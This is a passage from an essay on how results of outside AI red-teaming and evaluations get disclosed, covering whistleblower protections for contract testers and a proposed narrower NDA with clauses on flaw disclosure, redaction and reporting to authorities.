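| Nothing | Not even that a test took place | Lowest risk of leaks, and the easiest for a developer to accept | No public pressure to fix anything |
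| A statement | Who tested what, why and when | Secret reviews become impossible | People may assume that the result was good |
| A summary | The main findings, the tester's access, important limits and recommendations | Quick to write and check for secrets | Nobody can examine the evidence |
| A detailed report | Also the methods, evidence and reasoning | Outsiders can disagree for good reasons, and other developers can learn from it | More work, and more sensitive material to remove |

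If OpenAI publishes no results from its biology bounty, the bounty is at the second degree, because its web page already gives the target, purpose and dates. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack reached the fourth degree, although OpenAI could still redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the terms. METR's November assessment is harder to place because it has the length and structure of a detailed report but lacks much of the evidence that normally makes such a report valuable.

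Even a bare statement can tell readers more than one might expect. Return to the model with a 50% chance of a serious weakness and a search that catches it 80% of the time, and assume that the developer publishes only clean results. If people know that a search took place and no result appears, they can conclude that it found the weakness. If they think there's only a 50% chance that anyone searched, the same silence raises the probability of a weakness to just 64%:

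0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) / [0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) + 0.5 × 0.5] = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 64%

The numerator is the probability that the weakness exists and no report appears, either because nobody searched or because the search found it. The denominator is the numerator plus the probability that the model is sound and nobody searched. In practice, developers also have innocent reasons for publishing nothing, so silence after a known test suggests a weakness but doesn't prove one.

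Someone has to decide what a summary leaves out, and a developer might want to drop an incident that caused no harm, even if it came close to causing a great deal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also discusses an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would be most likely to use it when the findings were bad. The paper recommends detailed reports at least every three months, along with the developer's plan for acting on them.

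### Can a contractor blow the whistle?

A tester who finds something alarming may need to tell a regulator before any report comes out. Whistleblower laws protect some people who do this, but many of these laws were written for employees, and outside testers often work for themselves or for an evaluation organisation.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to stop them. But it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover freelance red-teamers or METR's staff, because the developer doesn't employ them. The state's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The federal AI Whistleblower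 Protection Act, as introduced in 2025, also included independent contractors.

Some general American laws give contractors narrower protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule bars companies from using NDAs to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the commission. Neither helps much if a model is dangerous but the developer hasn't broken any law.

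European law is broader. The EU's whistleblower directive covers self-employed people, volunteers and those who work for contractors and suppliers, and people can't sign away its protection in an NDA. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to people who report breaches of the Act. A contractor who learns through work that a developer has broken the Act's rules should be protected, though it's less clear how this applies to a hobbyist in a bounty or to a tester outside the EU. British law protects "workers", which includes some contractors but generally not people who are genuinely in business for themselves.

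A contract can fill some of these gaps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators take a serious concern first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government body. It also recommends protecting individual evaluators against retaliation by their own organisation, which might prefer its staff to keep quiet if it depends on a developer for access.

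### A narrower agreement

A better agreement would list what the tester must keep secret and leave everything else open. In plain words, it could read:

1. The tester will keep secret any working attack, any dangerous content and any technical detail of the model that the developer has marked as confidential.
2. Either side may disclose that this agreement exists, who is paying, the main terms and what access the tester has. If the model is unreleased, both will wait until its release or for six months, whichever comes first.
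3. The tester may describe a flaw in general terms once the developer has fixed it, or 90 days after reporting it, whichever comes first. The developer may ask once for another 90 days, and an outside expert chosen by both sides will decide.
4. The tester may publish the overall result 30 days after testing ends, including the hours spent, the number of serious flaws reported and how many remain unfixed.
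5. The developer has 14 days to request cuts to a draft. It may remove only material that would help an attacker, reveal a trade secret, break a promise to someone else or disclose confidential legal advice. It must give a reason for each cut and may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable.
6. The tester may say that material is missing, what kind it is and whether the conclusions depend on it.
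7. If a flaw may affect another company's model, the tester may report it in confidence to that company's security team seven days after telling the developer.
8. The tester may report a serious danger or suspected lawbreaking to a public authority at any time, include confidential material and speak to a lawyer first. The developer will not sue the tester, close their account or withdraw work because of such a report.

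The 90-day period in the third clause follows the deadline that Project Zero, Google's security research team, usually gives software makers to fix a flaw. The agreement keeps the working attack secret, which addresses an objection AI developers may raise, that some jailbreaks have no complete fix after 90 days or even a year. Under the agreement, a tester in the biology bounty who reported a universal jailbreak on 22 June could have said by 20 September that one existed and what general kind it was, without revealing any of the prompt.

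The grounds for redaction resemble those that Dario Amodei proposed for Anthropic. His list includes "commercially sensitive" information, which could cover almost anything that might cost a company money. The narrower "trade secret" would still have let Anthropic remove estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's November assessment, but Anthropic would have had to justify each cut. METR already had the right in the sixth clause. It used a similar right in its spring risk report to assure readers that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. The developers had removed some supporting context without publicly marking each cut, so readers had to rely on that general assurance.

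Developers would probably find the seventh clause the hardest to accept, because it lets a tester give a competitor something the developer paid for. But the competitor would learn only about an attack that works on its own model, not how the developer built or trained the model that was tested. A developer that still objected could insist on sending the report through a shared channel, but would have to do so within the same seven days.

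Some developers will refuse these terms and look for testers who will sign anything. A single freelancer can't do much about that, and a young biologist who needs the money may reasonably accept a strict NDA. Evaluation organisations have more bargaining power if they all insist on the same minimum terms. The second, sixth and eighth clauses would be the best place to start, since they put almost no burden on an honest developer and readers would know when someone has kept evidence from them.
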